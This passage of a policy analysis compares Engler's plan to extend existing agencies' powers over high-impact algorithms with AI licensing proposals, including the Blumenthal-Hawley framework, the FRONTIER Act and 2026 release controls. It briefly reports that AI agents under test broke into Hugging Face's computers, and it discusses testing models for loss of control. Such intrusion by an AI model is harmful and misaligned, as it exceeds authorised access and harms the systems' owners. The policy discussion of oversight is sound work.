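These rights would fill a serious gap, but they are an addition to the designation rather than part of it. They would also make Engler's approach less distributed, because Congress or the courts would have to define discrimination for every field at once.

### Rewriting the old laws, and harms that no law covers

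Engler calls a full update of civil rights and consumer law "unquestionably better" than his own proposal, because Congress could fit each statute to the algorithms in its field. He rejects that option on political grounds. It would take an enormous amount of work, and he told FedScoop that even natural supporters might oppose it for fear that a long debate would end with weaker civil rights laws.

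The federal government's later attack on disparate impact makes that fear look reasonable. But Engler's bill could hardly avoid the same argument, because it would let agencies write rules against disparate impact. Its opponents would presumably demand that Congress define the term narrowly or remove it. The advantage of his route is that if the bill failed, Title VII and the other statutes would stay as they were, provided Congress hadn't amended them in the meantime.

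Engler's Brookings colleague Mark MacCarthy endorsed the plan within weeks. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, MacCarthy (2023) compared it with a white paper in which the British government asked existing regulators to consider broad principles such as safety, fairness and redress. He thought Engler's plan improved on this by giving regulators specific powers, and he wanted Congress to put it at the top of its agenda.

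MacCarthy added that no existing agency regulates some of the harms AI can worsen, such as invasions of privacy, political manipulation and misinformation, which he thought existing law did not address. He wanted Congress to pass laws on the harms themselves, including a national privacy law and disclosure rules for online political advertising, and to create a regulator for digital platforms with authority over the AI they use. Engler largely agrees. He says a new agency deserves consideration for data privacy and online platforms, and a central body might also deal with large AI models. His case for existing agencies therefore covers only decisions that an agency already regulates.

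### What the agencies have done since 2023

The most useful test is the rule on automated valuation models, the programs that lenders use to estimate what a house is worth. Engler cited the proposed version, published in June 2023. The final version appears in the Federal Register as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, but the six agencies didn't propose it until almost thirteen years later. They finished it only fourteen months after that, with about fifty comments to consider, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. Most of the delay came before the formal procedure began, so a faster procedure would have done little to shorten it.

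The agencies did use their knowledge of the field, building on guidance that the banking regulators had issued in 2010. The statute named four aims:

- a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protection against manipulated data;
- avoidance of conflicts of interest;
- random testing.

It also let the agencies add other factors they thought appropriate, and they added compliance with non-discrimination law. But the rule leaves each lender to design its own policies and controls according to its size and risks, which is much less specific than a reader of Engler's argument would expect.

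The rule also does not cover the companies that build the models. Some commenters wanted it to, because lenders have no control over how vendors create their models. The agencies replied that the statute applies to mortgage originators and to firms that package mortgages into securities, and that these firms should be able to get help from their vendors. Engler's designation would have let the agencies regulate the vendors directly.

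The rule has survived so far. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's page on it, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), lists it as final. A House resolution to cancel the Federal Reserve's part of the rule has not advanced since it was introduced in February 2025, according to congress.wiki.

Policy is nevertheless moving toward wider use of the models. A March 2026 executive order directed regulators to consider expanding AI valuation, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) reports. In August three trade associations asked the agencies to let lenders use automated tools without prior approval for their main review of a property, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026).

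The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not get as far. In July 2023 it proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers whose software predicts or steers investors' behavior. The rule would have required a firm to eliminate or neutralize any conflict of interest in which the software put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after the change of administration.

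The EEOC issued guidance on hiring software in 2022 and 2023, but no binding rule, and took the guidance off its website in January 2025. That April, an executive order made enforcing disparate-impact law a low priority for federal agencies, well before the Justice Department's opinion against the EEOC's older guidelines.

This is a weak record for agencies that were supposed to know their fields best. But a lack of expertise was rarely the obstacle, and the same president would have appointed the leaders of a central AI regulator. The home-valuation rule outlasted the change of administration, while the EEOC's guidance lasted only days into the new one, which gives some support to Engler's insistence on binding rules. One surviving rule is weak evidence, though, and the designation would still depend on agencies that wanted to use it.

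### Loper Bright and an explicit grant of power

Courts have also become less deferential to agencies since Engler wrote. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

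The ruling makes it riskier for agencies to interpret old laws broadly to cover new technology. If the CFPB decided that a company selling credit scores was a "creditor", a judge would no longer have to accept that reading just because it was reasonable. This strengthens Engler's case for new legislation over creative use of existing powers.

A statute modeled on his proposal would be in a better position, because *Loper Bright* lets Congress explicitly give an agency discretion. The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. Engler's definition of a category includes wording that gives such discretion ("as determined by a covered agency"), so the EEOC would have a good chance of defending a decision to treat all twelve résumé screeners as one category.

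The test of existing authority has no such wording. A judge would probably decide independently whether the Department of Education already regulates college pricing, and could reject a designation solely because it does not. Even an explicit grant would not protect a badly reasoned rule, so an agency would still need good evidence from its subpoenas.

### The White House framework of March 2026

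The Trump administration also prefers existing agencies. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, opposes "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It would rely on regulators with subject-matter expertise and on industry-led standards.

Unlike Engler's proposal, the framework would not give agencies general authority to subpoena models and data or new authority to write rules for high-impact algorithms. Its preference for existing regulators appears among measures to remove barriers to innovation, such as regulatory sandboxes (programs for testing AI applications).

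The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, but could not penalize an AI developer for another party's unlawful conduct involving its models. Engler, by contrast, wants regulators to focus on vendors.

The two plans do share one idea. The framework asks that states not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, which treats a decision in much the same way whether a person or a program makes it. Engler also wants the same regulator to oversee both kinds of decision, but he thinks it needs additional powers when software is involved.

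## How the proposal compares with an AI licensing agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, soon after Engler published his proposal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, released a short framework for an AI law centered on a licensing agency.

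Under the terms Senator Blumenthal's office published, an independent oversight body would register companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general.

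The framework lists aims without specifying whether a license would cover a company or an individual model. A company license would resemble a restaurant permit, which involves inspecting the kitchen but not tasting every dish, while a license for each model would be closer to drug approval. The conditions all concern programs that the developer maintains, which suggests a company license. None clearly requires a model to pass its tests.

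### Frontier models and high-risk uses

The framework combines two policies that people support for different reasons. Licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is mostly a response to what such a model might do regardless of who uses it, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Engler's designation doesn't address that danger. Licensing high-risk uses is a direct alternative to Engler's designation, because both would cover the same hiring, credit and insurance software.

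Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors, argue for licensing high-risk uses in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want developers to show before deployment that a system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and open to correction. Engler's eight kinds of rule cover many of the same requirements, so the main disagreement is over who has to act first. Malgieri and Pasquale would keep a résumé-screening system off the market until its vendor had justified it, while Engler would leave it to the agency to act first.

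The table compares Engler's designation with the senators' framework.

| | CASC | Blumenthal-Hawley framework |
|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | Categories of software that affect decisions an agency already regulates | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models used in high-risk situations |
| When the duty begins | When an agency's rule takes effect, usually after the software is in wide use | Before deployment |
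| Who bears the burden of proof | The agency, which must show that the category meets the legal tests | The developer, which must show that it meets the license conditions |
| Which harms count | Lost access to health care, equal opportunity or essential services | Any harm the law recognizes, including breaches of privacy and civil rights |
| Who decides | The existing agency for the field | A new independent oversight body |

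### A hiring tool, a loan model and a break-in

Suppose one of the twelve vendors in the imaginary hiring market sells a screening tool that penalizes women. If the EEOC took four years to designate the category and write a rule, the twelve vendors would score 2.88 million applications in the meantime, and only the older discrimination laws would protect applicants. A licensing body could catch an obviously biased new tool before its first sale if it counted hiring as high-risk.

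The twelve existing tools are a harder problem for licensing because they are already on sale. The licensing body would have to take them all off the market at once or let sales continue while it reviewed the applications. At one review a month, the last vendor would wait a year. In his Brookings paper, Engler imagines that an agency might govern two to five categories, or 30 to 75 across fifteen agencies. With twelve vendors in each category, a body that licensed every product would face 360 to 900 applications, not counting software updates. Under Engler's proposal, agencies would instead write one set of rules per category.

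Licensing the vendor also does little about bias that comes from an employer's cut-off score, whereas the EEOC could write rules for both the vendor and the employer.

In the second case, a bank gives a general-purpose model each loan applicant's file, asks for a rating from 1 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60. Under Engler's scheme, a banking regulator could require the bank to test the ratings for discrimination and explain its rejections. As with the recruiter's chatbot, the rules probably wouldn't apply to the model's developer. A licensing agency would oversee the developer, but the developer would test the model before the bank wrote its instructions, so those tests couldn't show whether the bank's ratings were fair.

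A license for the model and a rule for the bank could work together. The two proposals would overlap somewhat, because the senators' framework gives people notice of automated decisions and a right to human review, and Engler's list includes similar rules. Congress would have to decide which regulator enforced the overlapping rules.

The third case is a real one from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engler's designation would not have applied, because the break-in didn't affect anyone's access to a job, a loan or health care. A licensing agency might have helped, but only if its authority covered testing. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so a license required only for release would have come too late. LawAI, a legal research group, responded to that summer's failures by calling for mandatory incident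 reporting and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

Engler does not claim to deal with large models as such. He told FedScoop that a central AI body could do other useful things and was "maybe" still worth considering. His objection that two regulators would oversee one decision is strong against licenses for hiring and credit software, but very weak against a frontier-model agency that did not regulate those fields. If the senators had dropped high-risk uses from their licensing plan, Congress could have passed both proposals with little conflict.

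### The case for approval before release

A developer knows more about its system than any regulator and gains the most from releasing it, so it seems fair that the developer should have to show that it is safe. Keeping a product off the market while the evidence is uncertain matters a lot when the harm would be severe and permanent. A court can order an employer to pay a rejected applicant, but it can't undo an attack with a biological weapon, so the argument for licensing is stronger for frontier models than for résumé screeners. It still applies to some extent to screeners, because so few rejected applicants sue.

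The usual model for an AI licensing agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, attributes the FDA's strength to its power to keep a drug off the market until the agency approves it. Fines are a weaker threat because the largest technology firms can treat them as "little more than a budget line". Engler's civil penalties have the same weakness, although an injunction against selling a product would still hurt a vendor.

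The point at which to require approval is less obvious for AI than for drugs. A drug company has to sell its product to make money from it, but an AI company can profit from a model it uses only internally. The AI Now Institute points out that requiring a license for every company that builds AI for its own use would mean treating Walmart as an AI company.

It is also unclear what a general-purpose model would have to be safe for. The FDA evaluates whether a drug treats a particular disease at an acceptable risk. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, wrote in response to the senators' framework that licensing would first require definitions of safety, responsibility and harm. Neel Guha and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that common regulatory goals can conflict, so that no license could secure all of them. For example, a regulator that required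 both privacy and fairness for a license would have to decide how a developer can test for racial bias without collecting data on race.

The senators' version avoids some of these difficulties because an auditor can check that a testing program exists without deciding what counts as safe. But for the same reason, a license would be fairly weak evidence of safety.

### Capture, unclear boundaries and new entrants

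Critics of licensing worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FDA, a model for AI licensing, also illustrates this risk. The AI Now Institute cites one 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates those fees with the industry every five years and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. A body that licensed a handful of AI companies could easily come to depend on them for money and expertise.

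The framework's strong conflict-of-interest rules for staff would not fix the problem with fees, but Congress could fund the body from general taxes. Engler's approach offers some protection because software vendors are a small part of what the EEOC deals with. However, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is also on his list, gets its budget mainly from fees on the banks it supervises.

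Licensing also needs a clear boundary, because a company that lacks a required license is breaking the law. Proposals for frontier models often set the boundary by the amount of computation used in training, commonly 10²⁶ operations. The AI Now Institute objected that this threshold excluded every model then in operation, and that a system's risks depend heavily on where people use it. For high-risk uses, NAIAC (2023), a committee that advised the White House on AI, noted wide disagreement about which uses belong on the list. Engler considers it an advantage of his approach that Congress would not have to maintain such a list. His own tests also leave some borderline cases uncertain, but a mistake has milder consequences under his scheme because software outside a designated category stays legal to sell.

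The cost of a license may also keep out new companies. If applying for a license cost $600,000, a vendor with 60,000 applicants a year would pay the equivalent of $10 per applicant in the first year, while a newcomer with 500 would pay $1,200. This is one reason to be suspicious when the head of a leading company asks for licensing, as Altman did. A regulator could charge small firms less or give them temporary licenses. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because they already cost so much to train that a license would add only a small percentage.

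### From the 2023 framework to the release controls of 2026

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower plan, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems to the Department of Energy, which would test whether people could use them as weapons or lose control of them. Developers could not deploy a new model until they had complied. The bill seems to require that systems take the tests but not that they pass, which would make it weaker than drug approval. It also leaves out ordinary hiring and lending software, so it hardly competes with Engler's proposal.

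The Trump administration then began to control releases without a new statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have required licensing without authority from an existing or new statute.

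The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to hold models back. It barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. On June 12 Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models altogether, and it restored them on July 1. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

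*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the OpenAI case as settling whether the government was singling out Anthropic. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. The description fits the government's power to delay a release, but a normal licensing law would also require the conditions for approval to be public and let a company appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

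The secrecy makes another objection to licensing more concrete. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* treats the Anthropic case partly as punishment for the company's earlier dispute with the government over military use. Outsiders cannot easily check that suspicion while the criteria stay secret. The case is evidence against leaving approval to officials without published standards, but weaker evidence against the independent, statute-bound body the senators proposed in 2023. Engler's agencies would have to publish their proposed rules and answer comments, which would make it harder to single out one company in secret.

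### Licensing the auditors

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department who would license independent organizations to assess the biggest AI companies. The companies themselves would not need a license, but large developers would have to register and pay a fee.

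The heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in this tier. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the government on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The assessments would cover internal use as well as release, including a case like the Hugging Face break-in. A developer would also have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of learning of it.

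A verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, also within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the burden of proof would rest with the government, as in Engler's scheme.

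These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the kind of informal control the administration used in June, though officials might still cite another reason, such as ordinary export policy.

The bill moves the risk of capture to the verifiers, who would compete for about five very rich clients. Its sponsors anticipated this, so a verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice. Congress's auditor would also report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. Whether these safeguards are enough probably depends on how willing the under secretary is to revoke a license when few other verifiers could take over.

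Two details look weak. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods may well produce dangerous models with less computation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out that the office that would do most of the work is created by a single line in the definitions. That office would have 180 days to write its main rules, which seems optimistic given the deadlines missed under the Dodd-Frank Act.

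The bill covers almost none of what Engler's proposal addresses. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A screening tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not meet that definition. The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how companies use AI. An earlier draft would have overridden more state law, and the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed that provision, according to Representative Trahan's office.

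Neither this bill nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had become law by early December 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were citing the break-ins by AI agents to press for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act before the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.
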